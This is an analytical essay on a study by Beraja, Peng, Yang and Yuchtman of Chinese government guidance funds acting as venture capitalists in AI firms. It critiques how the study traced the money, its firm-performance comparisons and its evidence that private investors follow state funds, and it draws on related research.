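# Governments as Venture Capitalists in AI: The Study of China's State Funds by Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman

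## How China's government venture funds work, and how their money is traced to AI firms

Venture capital (VC) is money that investors put into young firms in exchange for a share of ownership. The state is one of the largest suppliers of VC in China. Since the early 2000s, central, provincial and city governments have set up more than 1,800 funds to buy stakes in firms, usually in industries the government considers strategic, such as artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese officials call these funds government guidance funds.

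The fullest account of what these funds do in AI comes from the economists Martin Beraja of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wenwei Peng and David Y. Yang of Harvard, and Noam Yuchtman of Oxford. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman had earlier studied how Chinese government purchases of facial recognition software stimulated innovation. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a working paper published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research in July 2024, compares the investments of 1,863 government funds with those of private VC funds. The peer-reviewed version, *Government as venture capitalists in artificial intelligence*, appeared in February 2025 in volume 4 of *Entrepreneurship and Innovation Policy and the Economy*.

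"Governments as Venture Capitalists in AI" bears on whether a state that buys stakes in AI firms chooses and supports them as well as private investors do. In theory, there are reasons to expect either answer. A government that owns part of a firm has a reason to choose well because it profits when the firm grows, unlike a government that only gives subsidies. But officials may care more about local jobs or national strategy than returns, and control over investments gives them opportunities for corruption.

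### Who founds the funds, pays for them and runs them

A VC fund is normally a partnership. The general partner manages the fund and chooses its investments. The limited partners supply most of the money and are supposed to stay out of those choices in return for limited liability. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) link this form's dominance in China to a 2007 partnership law.

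A sponsoring agency starts a government fund by setting a fundraising target, paying in part of the sum from its budget (tax revenue and land sales) and seeking other investors for the rest. Many of these investors are state-owned enterprises and state-run banks, as Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) point out in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*. Officials call the other investors' money "social capital", although the phrase suggests private money. The National Manufacturing Industry Transformation and Upgrading Fund, which had about 21 billion dollars when it opened in 2019, has no private shareholders. Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, list its main shareholders as the Ministry of Finance with 15 percent and an arm of the China Development Bank with 14 percent, followed by insurers, the state tobacco company and several local governments.

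Accounts differ on how much of a fund's capital the sponsor itself supplies. Beraja and colleagues describe it as supplying the majority. Luong and colleagues, who worked through hundreds of Chinese-language documents, found that most funds aim to raise 70 to 80 percent from outside investors, leaving the sponsor 20 to 30 percent. The difference is smaller if state firms and banks are counted as part of the government. Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, cite a national audit of 235 funds from 2016, in which private capital made up 15 percent of the money raised.

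The working paper's account of who makes the investment decisions needs a larger correction. It says a government agency typically acts as general partner, makes the investment decisions and keeps a veto. But Wei and colleagues quote a 2008 decree under which guidance funds "should not directly conduct venture investment activities"; officials were to oversee and guide while VC firms invested. Officials still intervene in some funds. In a survey that Wei and colleagues cite, finance departments or state-asset supervisors had observers in 31 percent of the funds, gave final approval in 29 percent and sat on investment committees in 25 percent.

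Li and Ban interviewed fund managers and policy experts in China and found that the managers are mostly state-owned asset management and VC companies. Luong and colleagues also mention independent professionals and firms that an agency sets up to manage a fund. An agency sometimes acts as general partner itself, but that is probably not the usual arrangement. In many funds, the person who picks start-ups works for a company that the state owns or hires. Officials watch closely and can sometimes veto an investment, but a fund's purchase may still not reflect the government's own judgment of the firm.

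Most funds also face rules on where they invest, in which sectors and at what stage. The rules on location are the most exact. A government fund that puts money into another fund (a sub-fund) commonly requires the sub-fund's manager to invest between one and two times that sum in local firms. Li and Ban report that Ningbo set the multiple at 1.5 in 2019 and lowered it to 1.2 in 2023. For every billion yuan from the city, a manager must now invest 1.2 billion yuan in Ningbo, even if firms in Shanghai promise better returns. Foshan also rewards local investment. Managers who beat a benchmark yield and invest 1.5 times the city's money locally may keep up to 40 percent of the extra profit, or half if they invest more than twice the city's money locally. Central rules from 2011 steer the funds towards strategic industries such as new energy, new medicine and new materials. Later rules added a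 preference for early-stage firms, and the State Council's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025) have since revised the framework.

### From a slow start to a boom

A management committee in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, introduced the model in 2002. Three years later the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, gave it national standing in a decree of three paragraphs. Growth stayed modest while ministries worked out a legal framework between 2007 and 2012. Then came the boom: from 2013 to 2018 an average of 238 new local funds opened each year. From 2019 the average dropped to 115, which Beraja and colleagues attribute mainly to a slower economy and stricter regulation. (The two averages imply roughly 1,900 funds, slightly more than the 1,863 in their dataset. They do not explain the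 difference.)

The boom was partly imitation, as local officials competed to have funds of their own. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) adds a fiscal cause. In 2014 China amended its Budget Law to limit local debt, and the State Council barred local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. Local officials' promotions still depended on economic growth, so they needed another way to support industry, and the central government approved of buying stakes in companies. To test this explanation, Cheng and colleagues compared cities that had relied on subsidies to different degrees. For each additional percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate, government VC investment rose by 0.4 percent after the reform. After controlling for other city characteristics, they found no sign that these cities had been following different trends before 2014.

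### Following the money through four layers

Government funds invest largely through intermediate funds, which handle 82 percent of the transactions and 73 percent of the money. A list of the government funds' direct investments would therefore include few firms. Many intermediate funds also invest in further funds, so Beraja and colleagues had to follow the money through each fund to learn which firms received it.

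Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman used three databases. Two of them, Zero2IPO and CVSource, are commercial services that track venture capital and private equity deals in China. These two provided the list of government funds, with each fund's founding agency, contributors, capital, location and known direct investments. The third, Tianyancha, holds the official registration records of more than 80 million Chinese businesses, including their past and present shareholders. These records cover VC funds as well as ordinary companies, so they can be used to trace government money to AI firms. Fei had already used them to identify government money in VC funds.

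The procedure runs as follows:

1. Look up each government fund in the shareholder records and note everything in which it holds or has held a stake. These holdings form the first layer.
2. Where a holding is a firm that makes goods or sells services, stop and record the firm.
3. Where a holding is another fund, look up what that fund owns, which gives the next layer.
4. Continue to the fourth layer at most.

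The researchers linked more than 90 percent of the government funds' money to operating firms, then added data on each firm's location, industry, founding year, software products and patents.

Suppose, for example, that a city fund puts 100 million yuan into a 500 million yuan provincial technology fund, and so owns 20 percent of it. The provincial fund puts 200 million into a 400 million yuan robotics fund and owns half of it. The robotics fund then pays 30 million yuan for a stake in a start-up that builds warehouse robots. The provincial fund is the first layer, the robotics fund is the second, and the start-up is the third, where the search ends. If each owner counts in proportion to its share, the city has put 3 million yuan into the start-up (20 percent of 50 percent of 30 million). If there were two more funds between the robotics fund and the start-up, the start-up would be in the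 fifth layer and the search would miss it.

The proportional split in the example is an assumption. Beraja and colleagues describe how they found the firms but give no rule for dividing a purchase among a fund's owners. The lack of a rule has little effect on counts of firms but matters more for dollar totals.

Real chains look much the same. The national manufacturing fund owns 29.93 percent of a fund in Sichuan, which has invested in a medical technology company, a maker of smart meters and a display manufacturer. The Sichuan fund's manager is formally a private company, but a provincial state holding company backs it. A national fund that opened in December 2025 will also pass its money through regional funds and sub-funds, according to Yicai's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*.

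### How much money, and how many AI firms

The tracing covers 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 firms. Between 2000 and 2023, 184 billion dollars of government fund money went to 9,623 AI firms in more than 20,000 transactions. AI's share of the money invested by government funds, at 23 percent, is only slightly higher than its 21 percent share for private VC funds.

The often-quoted figure of 1.4 million counts all the AI firms that the four economists found in the business registry, whether or not anyone invested in them. Government funds backed about 0.7 percent of these firms. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI) misread the figure in its brief on the study, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, writing that 23 percent of the investment went to 1.4 million AI-related firms. The working paper's phrasing makes this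 mistake easy to make.

The headline total of 912 billion dollars has a problem of its own. In their introduction Beraja and colleagues present it as money that the funds invested over the decade to mid-2023. In the data section it is the funds' total capital. Beraja and colleagues repeated the first version in a summary for the website VoxChina in November 2024. The difference is not trivial, because a fund can raise money and leave it idle. Wei and colleagues counted 1,849 government funds in 2021 and found that only 34 percent of them had made even one investment. (They relied on Zero2IPO, which misses some deals, so the true share is probably higher.)

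The 912 billion dollars more likely refers to the funds' capital than to the money they invested. If 184 billion dollars is 23 percent of the money invested, the total invested is about 800 billion. Li and Ban put investors' confirmed contributions to guidance funds in 2022 at 6.61 trillion yuan, which is almost exactly 912 billion dollars at the mid-2023 exchange rate of about 7.25 yuan to the dollar. The match could be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to be careful with the working paper's comparison of the funds' yearly investments to all US spending on industrial policy, which it puts on the same scale. Investments also differ from most subsidies in that the state gets a stake it can later sell.

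The label "AI firm" is also loose. A firm counts if its business description in the registry contains any of a list of keywords. Some are narrow, such as "deep learning" and "computer vision", but others, such as "automation", "robotics" and "big data", also fit a company that installs conveyor belts or sells customer databases. The average firm in the AI group had produced fewer than one AI software product by the end of 2023, so many of the 1.4 million may have little to do with developing AI. Using the same keywords for government and private investors limits the bias in comparing them, but may not remove it. Cheng and colleagues found that government VC leans more towards manufacturing than private VC does, and a keyword like "automation" would pick up the most firms that don't develop AI in that sector.

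The other weakness is in the commercial databases. Zero2IPO and CVSource depend largely on public disclosures and on what investors report about themselves, and Beraja and colleagues warn that this may overrepresent prominent, late-stage and successful deals. For government funds, shareholder records help fill the gap because they list stakes that nobody announced. The economists describe no such name-by-name matching for private funds, whose 331,302 recorded investments come from the same three databases. If failed deals are missing mainly on the private side, private investors will look more skilful than they are.

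## Comparing the firms that state and private funds choose, and how those firms grow

Private VC funds in China cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more widely. To compare both with the locations of AI firms, Beraja and colleagues divide each province's share of the country's government fund capital by its share of AI firm headquarters, then do the same for private funds. A province with 4 percent of the government capital and 2 percent of the AI firms would have a ratio of two. Government capital is roughly in proportion to AI firms, and the provinces with more than their share are mostly poor. Private funds show the opposite pattern, and many poorer provinces have almost no private VC.

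The economists attribute this to limits on moving within China. Some founders cannot move to a technology hub, so private investors there may never meet a promising founder from an inland province. A local government fund can invest instead. Consistent with this, hometown funds supply a larger share of government VC money in less developed regions than in rich ones.

A simpler explanation, though, is that every province has a government that can set up a fund, and many of these funds must invest locally. SCCEI also gives this as a likely reason for the spread. The map would look much the same even if founders could move freely. It shows that state money reaches places that private money does not, but it doesn't show that good firms there lacked funding.

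Cheng and colleagues mapped 107,109 government VC deals in all industries and found that these deals, too, are concentrated on the coast. Many inland cities went years without one. This is compatible with the spread that Beraja and colleagues found, because they compare the funds' capital with the number of AI firms in each province, whereas Cheng and colleagues count deals by city. A fund based inland can also invest on the coast through other funds.

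### Weaker records, faster growth

Government and private funds share four of their top five sectors, including electronics manufacturing and software services. Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman find differences between the funds when they compare individual AI firms. They measure a firm's prior software production by the number of AI software products it had before its first investment, and its later performance by its total at the end of 2023.

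The paper's regressions compare funded AI firms with unfunded ones, controlling for founding year and province. They cover about 1.45 million firms, almost none of which received VC. An unfunded firm has no investment date, so the economists take its prior software production from the third year after its founding, when funded firms typically get their first investment. The table's estimates for total output and growth also control for the firm's age and prior software production.

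| Difference from comparable firms without VC | Government VC | Private VC |
|---|---|---|
| Prior software production (products) | +1.08 | +3.06 |
| Total software production by 2023 (products) | +6.3 | +14.4 |
| Growth in software production (percentage points) | +507 | +380 |

Private funds chose firms with stronger records, and those firms later produced more software. Government-backed firms did better only in percentage growth.

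The working paper overstates the difference in records when it describes privately backed firms as having produced three times as much software at the time of investment. Three is the ratio between the two gaps in the first row, 3.06 and 1.08, and each gap is a distance from unfunded firms. Elsewhere the economists give the actual averages: 7.16 prior products for firms with private money and 5.57 for firms with government money, a difference of 29 percent. (Firms with both kinds of money count in both averages, which pulls the two figures together.)

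### Why the ranking depends on the measure

Suppose a government fund backs a firm with one software product and a private fund backs a firm with three. By 2023 the first firm has six products and the second has 15. The government-backed firm has grown faster in percentage terms, by 500 percent compared with 400 percent, but the gap between the firms has widened from two products to nine. Which firm grew more depends on whether growth is measured as a percentage or as the number of products added.

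The small starting numbers strongly affect the comparison of growth rates. Among the real firms, those with government money went from an average of 5.57 products to 19.53, a rise of 251 percent, and those with private money went from 7.16 to 24.10, a rise of 237 percent. The two groups' averages therefore grew at nearly the same rate. The regressions show a much larger difference because they average each firm's own growth rate, which gives a firm that went from one product to ten the same weight as one that went from 50 to 500. The government estimate is also less precise, with a margin of error of about 100 percentage points either way, compared with 20 for the private one.

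Firms that started with no products are a bigger problem, because percentage growth from zero is undefined. The average firm in the sample had 0.71 prior products, so at least 29 percent of the firms, or some 420,000, must have had none. But the growth regressions leave out only about 2,300 firms, so the economists must have given a growth rate to hundreds of thousands of firms that started from nothing. They do not explain how in the 2024 draft. A firm that went from zero products to six would show growth of 600 percent if they added one to every count, but 0 percent if they recorded all growth from zero as 0 percent. Government-backed firms had fewer products to begin with, so more of them probably started at zero, and the choice of method could determine which group appears to grow faster.

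### Whether the state picks well

The firms that government funds choose start with less and grow faster than those that private funds choose. This comparison is not causal, so it does not show that government funds are good at spotting hidden promise. Several other factors could produce the same numbers.

The timing of investment may affect the comparison of how firms grow. Government funds often invest earlier in a firm's life than private funds do, when the firm has few products and more years to grow before its products are counted in 2023. The regressions control for a firm's age but not for the time since the investment.

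Of the 9,623 government-backed AI firms, 4,115 also have private investors. The regressions add the two effects together, so a firm with both kinds of funding would have about 21 more products than a comparable unfunded firm (6.3 plus 14.4). If either kind of investor does more for a firm that also has the other kind, the estimate for government money will include some of that extra gain.

Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that a fund's portfolio depends partly on which firms accept its money. If founders with strong records can raise private money and prefer it, government funds will end up with weaker firms even if they would rather have backed the stronger ones.

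A weaker software record may not mean a younger or riskier firm. In data on 415,662 deals, Cheng and colleagues found that firms backed by government VC are older and have more registered capital than those backed by private VC. They suggest this is because officials want to avoid losses and create jobs quickly. Their data cover every industry, not just AI. But an established manufacturer with "automation" in its business description might have no AI software when a government fund invests, and its first few products would then look like very fast growth. Neither study tests this possibility.

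A count of software products also leaves out quality and profit, so a program that nobody buys adds as much to it as one with millions of users. The economists do not calculate output per yuan invested, so a fund could look successful simply because it spent more. In their VoxChina summary, they call for more evidence on whether the innovation justifies the investment.

Beraja and colleagues argue that the performance of state-backed firms conflicts with theories that stress corruption, biased officials or wasted resources. These firms had six more products than comparable firms, which would be surprising if the funds had mostly paid off friends who did nothing with the money. However, the comparison group is a low standard, because the average firm in the sample had fewer than one product by 2023. Pure waste looks unlikely, but a fund could waste much of its money and still produce this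 result.

### The hometown advantage

Funds seem to do better when they invest in local firms. Beraja and colleagues compared firms that had money from a hometown fund with firms whose investors were all based elsewhere, separately for government and private funds. In both comparisons, the two groups had similar records before investment. By 2023, firms with a hometown government fund had produced 1.7 more products than other government-backed firms, after allowing for age and prior software production. For hometown private funds, the difference was 4.8 products. Relative to each group's average output, the advantage is about 9 percent for government funds and 20 percent for private ones.

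The economists read this as evidence of selection, arguing that local funds can see qualities that a firm's software count does not capture, such as the founder's reputation or the strength of the team. But help after the investment would produce the same pattern. A nearby investor can visit every week and introduce customers, and a city government can offer land, permits and contracts. Public contracts helped the facial recognition firms in the economists' earlier work, so contracts awarded after the investment could explain part of the growth.

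The hometown advantage is larger for private funds, which can't hand out permits or public contracts, so favours from officials are probably not the main reason for the hometown effect as a whole. Local knowledge and hands-on help are both still plausible explanations. To separate them, a researcher would need something like a comparison between firms that a hometown fund narrowly accepted and firms that it narrowly rejected. The existing comparison could also reflect differences within provinces, since a firm in a technology district has more local funds nearby and more skilled engineers to hire.

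### Later studies of innovation

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 use patents instead of software counts, and most of them follow firms over time. Their usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a firm's patents after a government fund invests with the change over the same years in firms that the funds did not back. This removes fixed differences between firms, but it does not rule out that funds choose firms that were already about to grow quickly.

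Of these studies, *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation*, a 2026 preprint, most directly compares state and private investors. It covers start-ups outside the core AI industry that received VC between 2010 and 2019, and matches those with government money to similar ones with private money. The government-backed start-ups produced significantly more AI patents. The effect was weaker in regions with more corruption and stronger in the second half of the decade, when China's AI policies had matured. The result favours state funds, but officials were asking for AI patents, so a firm with a state investor had a reason to file them whether or not they were useful, and more AI patents need not mean more innovation overall.

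Most of the other studies compare firms that have government money with firms that don't, so they cannot show whether private investors would have done better. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Can government-guided funds promote innovation output in strategic emerging enterprises?*, followed 731 listed companies in strategic industries from 2010 to 2023. Government fund investment was associated with a rise of roughly 28 percent in patents granted (measured as patents plus one, to include firms with none), though the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. To rule out the possibility that innovative firms attract the funds, Zhao and Zhang ran a second test that predicted each firm's funding from how often other firms in its industry received such money. The estimate became almost 15 times as large, which would imply a 35-fold increase in patents, too large to be believable.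 Industries that attract government funds also attract subsidies and tax breaks, and the test probably picks up their effects too.

*The Influence Mechanism of Government Venture Capital* (2025) finds a larger effect among "little giants", smaller firms that the government has singled out for specialised and innovative work. It uses 13,205 observations of listed firms from 2013 to 2023. Government VC raised patent applications by about 4.4 a year, a quarter of the average of 17.5, and the gains came in the two years after the investment. R&D spending also rose. But a firm earns the label partly by innovating, so the sample leaves out government-backed firms that failed early. Listed companies are also a poor guide to start-ups, which have less money and are harder for investors to judge.

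These two studies also help assess whether state funds make up for missing private investors in poorer provinces. Zhao and Zhang found a clear gain in the east and practically none in the centre and west combined. Among the little giants, the gain was largest in the centre, at 9.6 applications a year, smaller in the east and not significant in the west. Neither study found the largest gains in the west, where they should appear if government money helps most where private money is scarcest. Both suggest that western firms lack other things they need to turn capital into inventions, such as universities, suppliers and active investors.

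Simple patent counts, like software counts, don't distinguish good inventions from bad ones. Two studies try to measure quality. *The Impact of Government‐Guided Funds on Enterprises Innovation Quality* (2026) follows firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2008 to 2023 and finds a significant improvement after government funds invest, especially in growing firms and in firms without political connections. The result for unconnected firms fits poorly with Zhao and Zhang, who found a significant effect only among state-owned companies. Cheng and colleagues extended their comparison of cities around the 2014 budget reform to patents. In cities that had relied more on subsidies, firms did not apply for more patents after the reform, but other inventors cited their patents more often. The number of patents granted also rose, but that result disappeared when the economists allowed for separate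 trends in each province. In *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*, written for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Isabelle Zhang reports instead that invention patents fell in cities that set up government funds, while design patents, which need no substantive review, rose.

The 2018–2019 trade war allowed a cleaner test, because Washington, not the Chinese funds, chose the tariffs. Chen, Gong and Li (2026) found in *Industrial policy in a new era* that private investors pulled back from the industries under tariff while government funds kept investing. Start-ups heavily exposed to the tariffs produced more patents if government VC had already been active in their area. The government funds were also more likely to put further money into start-ups with stronger innovation records. This differs from the AI results, though it concerns firms already backed by VC, not a fund's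 first choice among unknown ones.

How the state takes part in a deal may matter as much as whether it does. Xia, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Leading or facilitating?*, studied 13,475 small and medium-sized firms on the NEEQ, China's third-largest stock market, between 2007 and 2021. They looked at deals in which government and private investors put in money together. When the government investor played a supporting role rather than leading the deal, firms innovated more, had higher sales and fewer conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and more of them moved up to one of the main stock exchanges. Moving to a main exchange is closer to commercial success than a count of patents or products, and it is typically when VC investors make their largest profits. Private investors may well choose to lead the more promising deals, so part of the difference could come from the firms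 themselves.

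## Testing whether private investors follow the state

In China a start-up's prospects can depend on policies that the government has not yet announced. A city may be about to order image-recognition cameras, or a ministry may be preparing limits on the data they collect. Officials are more likely than private investors to know of such plans. When a government fund buys a stake in a firm, private investors may infer that the firm suits coming policy and invest in it too. Beraja and colleagues use this signalling argument to explain why private investors often follow government funds into AI firms. If they are right, government funds attract private capital that the firms would not otherwise have received, which economists call crowding in.

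### Who invests first

If private investors learn from the state, government money should usually arrive first. Among the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private money, the first government investment came before the first private one in about 71 percent of cases. In the rest, private money came first or both arrived together.

The economists put these 4,115 firms at 27 percent of the private funds' portfolio but don't say whether that is a share of firms, deals or money. By number of firms, the share would be 39 percent (4,115 of the 10,641 privately backed AI firms in their regressions). On either figure, most privately backed AI firms had no government money that the economists could trace, so private investors usually invest without a government signal.

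Government funds may also come first simply because they usually invest earlier in a firm's life. Many have instructions to favour young firms, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged financial firms to "invest early, invest small", as Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. Suppose government funds typically invest in a firm's second year and private funds in its fourth. Government money would then come first in most firms that got both, even if private investors ignored it. The economists do not estimate what share ordinary timing would produce, so it is hard to tell how strong the 71 percent figure is as evidence that private investors follow the state.

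Evidence from outside AI makes the timing explanation less certain. Cheng and colleagues found a preference for older firms, and Kwan reports in *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital* that state-owned fund managers favour middle- or late-stage projects because they fear blame for losing state assets.

Gaps in the data on private deals may also exaggerate the state's lead. If an early private stake is missing, a government fund that invested second will appear to have invested first.

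### The choice of firm and the money

Most government money reaches AI firms through other funds, so the managers of those funds picked many of the firms in which the state appears to have invested first. Private investors who want to know what officials think should therefore give more weight to the state's direct investments.

To test whether private investors follow the state, Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman study 6,679 AI firms that received government money before any private money. Of these firms, 53 percent later received private money. The table compares each group's chance of later private investment with that of firms that received indirect money from an out-of-town fund. The differences are in percentage points, after controlling for founding year and province. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate more than about two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to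 chance.

| Type of government investment | All firms | Below-average prior software production | Above-average prior software production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, hometown fund | +21.3 (4.2) | +23.4 (5.0) | +13.7 (4.5) |
| Direct, out-of-town fund | +16.5 (3.0) | +17.6 (3.0) | +11.3 (5.0) |
| Indirect, hometown fund | +6.9 (1.5) | +7.6 (1.7) | +4.7 (2.5) |
| Number of firms | 6,679 | 5,413 | 1,266 |
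| Share with follow-on private investment | 53% | 51% | 63% |

Private investors follow direct government investment far more often than indirect investment, though both give a firm government money. The economists infer that private investors respond more to the government's choice of a firm than to the money. The difference between hometown and out-of-town funds is less informative. For direct stakes, it is 4.8 points, about equal to its standard error.

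The inference would be stronger if the regression controlled for the size of the stake. Direct stakes may be larger, and a firm with more cash is less risky for the next investor. Direct deals may also be easier to find in the commercial databases, which favour prominent deals. If a firm's government deal was prominent enough to appear there, its private deals were probably recorded too. Many of the obscure firms that appear only in the shareholder records would fall into the indirect group, where private deals missing from the databases would look like a lack of interest from private investors.

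The sample figures appear inconsistent. If 53 percent of the 6,679 firms later got private money, that makes about 3,540 firms, but 71 percent of 4,115 is only about 2,920. Perhaps the regression also counts firms that received state and private money in the same year. The working paper does not explain the difference, and if this is the reason, some of the "follow-on" investments did not come after a state investment.

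The pattern also holds when the economists add AI firms that never had government money. This adds little, because fewer than 1 percent of all the AI firms in the registry ever received private VC. Almost any group of firms that had already attracted an investor would have a higher rate than that.

### Firms with weak records

A signal should matter most when investors have little else to go on. Consistent with this, Beraja and colleagues report that a direct hometown investment goes with a 23.4-percentage-point higher chance of private investment for firms with below-average prior software production, and a 13.7-point higher chance for the rest.

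The difference is 9.7 points. If the two samples are independent, its standard error is the square root of 5.0² + 4.5², or about 6.7. The difference is then 1.4 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about one time in seven. The difference is 6.3 points (standard error 5.8) for direct out-of-town investment and 2.9 points (standard error 3.0) for indirect hometown investment. All three differences have the sign the economists expect, but they come from the same firms, so they are not separate confirmations. The table alone does not establish the claim. A single regression on all the firms, with a term for the difference between the groups, would test the claim properly.

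The label "weak" also covers 81 percent of the firms. They fall below the average because a few firms with very many products pull it up.

### Other reasons for private money to follow

Private funds might have backed the same firms anyway. A government fund that buys a stake itself may examine the firm more closely than one that leaves the choice to someone else, and so choose firms that appeal to investors generally. Private money would then follow direct stakes more often than indirect ones, even if private investors never learned of the government's stakes. The economists say they cannot determine how governments identify promising firms, and their comparison does not show what private funds would have done without the state.

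The 2014 budget reform offers a better test, because it pushed some cities into government VC more than others. Cheng and colleagues found that for each 1 percent increase in a city's earlier subsidy rate, private VC deals rose by 0.35 percent after the reform, almost as much as government deals did. This is good evidence that the two kinds of investment grow together, but weaker evidence that one follows the other, because the figures are for whole cities and include deals in which government and private funds both invested.

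The same study attributes the rise in early-stage private deals partly to the government's role in certifying risky firms. But it defines an early-stage deal as one in a company that no VC firm had backed before. A private fund can therefore make such a deal together with a government fund but not after one, so any certification would have to happen when the two invest together.

Private investors may also follow the state for political connections. Kwan lists ties to local officials, and the favours that come with a government stake, among the things that attract them. Their motive matters for whether the funds work. Signalling helps capital reach good firms when the state has spotted them, but investors who follow the state for favours will back whichever firms officials prefer.

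Beraja and colleagues address part of this objection by arguing that local favouritism is unlikely to be the main cause, because among firms with weak records, private investors respond similarly to hometown and out-of-town stakes. The estimates, 23.4 and 17.6 points, are not very close, but the difference is within the margin of error. They concede that government connections and more complex forms of corruption may still play a role.

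Banks also seem to respond to state stakes. *Government Venture Capital* (Peking University HSBC Business School, 2026) uses records from a large Chinese commercial bank and links government VC to more borrowing and real investment by the funded firms. It finds no such link for private VC. Lenders could take a state stake as a sign that the firm is good or that the state will not let it fail.

The last difficulty is that some "private" funds hold state money. Colonnelli and colleagues found that the state partly owned about 38 percent of the fund managers active between 2015 and 2019, and about half of the investors who supplied them with capital. One state investor, quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, said half in jest that state capital can be traced to "virtually every fund". *Governments as Venture Capitalists in AI* does not explain how it classifies a privately run fund with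 a government investor. If such a fund can count as private, some of the private investment that follows state investment may include state money.

### What private fund managers think of state money

The signalling argument implies that private investors value the state's involvement. But Colonnelli, Li and Liu asked private fund managers whether they wanted the state as an investor in their own funds, and on average they did not.

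The researchers ran their field experiment in late 2019 with Zero2IPO, which also arranges introductions between fund managers and investors. Of the 1,600 fund management firms that received the survey, 688 responded. Each rated 20 invented investor profiles on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly varied the profiles' features, including size, location and government ties, to isolate the effect of each. Respondents had a reason to answer honestly, because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors. They were also told to assume that the investor was already interested.

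Government ties lowered the average rating by 0.114 points, a small effect given that ratings averaged 6.4 with a standard deviation of about 2. The effect falls to 0.079 points when comparing ratings by the same respondent. From the larger estimate and managers' preference for big investors, the researchers calculate that the average manager would give up nearly 70 million dollars of investment to avoid the state, but they acknowledge that their design is not suited to measuring magnitudes precisely.

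The drop varied widely across managers and investors. It was 0.173 points among managers with no state ownership, while partly state-owned managers showed no dislike of government investors. The best-performing private managers disliked them most. The drop was 0.327 points for investors with ties to the central government and 0.112 points for those with provincial ties, but ties to a local government had no significant effect.

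In a second survey in 2021, 361 of the managers chose interference in investment decisions as the main drawback of government investors and support from local government as the main advantage. In Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over* (2024), Jin Yuhang, who runs a VC firm in Sichuan, describes feeling like the "Minister of Investment Promotion".

These findings are compatible with private funds following the state into AI firms. A government that invests in a fund can press its manager to favour certain places or industries in every deal. A government stake in a start-up gives officials some influence over that start-up, but none over the other investments of a private fund that backs it. The private fund can benefit from the permits and contracts that the stake may bring while keeping control of its own decisions. The managers' neutral view of local governments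 fits this account, since local governments are the best placed to help a start-up.

But the experiment also suggests a test missing from the AI study, which is whether the private funds that follow the state are weaker than those that don't. They may be weaker if the best private managers are the most wary of the state and so avoid firms it partly owns. Beraja and colleagues count every private investor equally, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

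In the same experiment, Colonnelli and colleagues also had 312 suppliers of capital rate hypothetical fund managers, and the results support the idea of a signal. A manager who already had government investors scored 0.65 points higher, the largest effect of any trait they tested. Most of these suppliers were partly state-owned, but ownership made little difference to their preferences. The evidence that other investors like the state to invest first is cleaner here than in the AI data because the researchers assigned the traits at random, though it concerns investment in funds rather than start-ups. The researchers suggest that government investors add value for everyone else in a fund but keep so much of it that the manager would prefer to do without them.

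### Fewer private investors left to follow

State-linked investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital commitments that the data company Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market, including venture capital, in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to Chen. 执中ZERONE's *领投未来 湖南省私募股权市场发展报告* (2025) uses a narrower category of state capital and lists banks, insurers and industrial companies separately. That category rose from 45.2 percent in 2021 to 62.5 percent in the first eleven months of 2025. The wider figure probably includes state-owned firms from those other groups.

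The state's share grew even though the state committed less money. Total commitments fell from 2.01 trillion yuan in 2021 to 1.40 trillion in the first eleven months of 2025. Applying the wider shares to these totals shows that state-linked commitments fell from about 1.6 trillion yuan to about 1.3 trillion, while everyone else's fell by about two thirds, from roughly 420 billion to at most 140 billion.

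Many investors left for reasons unrelated to government funds, so their departure does not refute crowding in. Foreign capital fell from 91 percent of the money raised in 2006 to 2 percent in 2025, which Kwan attributes to tighter Chinese regulation and friction with the United States. The United States has also barred American investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Their departure does limit how much private money government funds can now attract, and Kwan judges that little has entered them.

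Government-linked investors went from fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025, according to a count by the data company PitchBook cited in Fortune. The count is far below the 20,000 deals in the AI study, probably because it does not trace indirect stakes. In some of the biggest rounds, private investors put in money alongside the state, but it is unclear who persuaded whom. DeepSeek took state money only in 2026, in what The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* describes as its first external funding round.

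According to Kwan, state-owned managers ran about 70 percent of the money in China's VC and private-equity funds by the end of 2025. Repeating the AI study with current data would therefore require tracing the owners and investors of the private funds as carefully as Beraja and colleagues traced the government funds. Otherwise, much of the money counted as private investment following the state could be state money.

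## Weighing the political aims of state investment

A government that buys a stake in an AI firm may want more than profit. Beraja and colleagues mention national strategy, local economic growth, and private gain for officials, who can use local investment rules to enrich themselves. The economists use these aims to explain why state and private funds might behave differently, but do not measure how much any aim affects what the funds buy.

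In their data, AI takes up almost the same share of government and private portfolios, and national and local government funds also resemble each other. This hints that officials did not push AI far beyond what other investors wanted, since the government share should then be higher. But private funds may have moved into AI because the state had made it a priority, so strong state influence could also produce similar shares.

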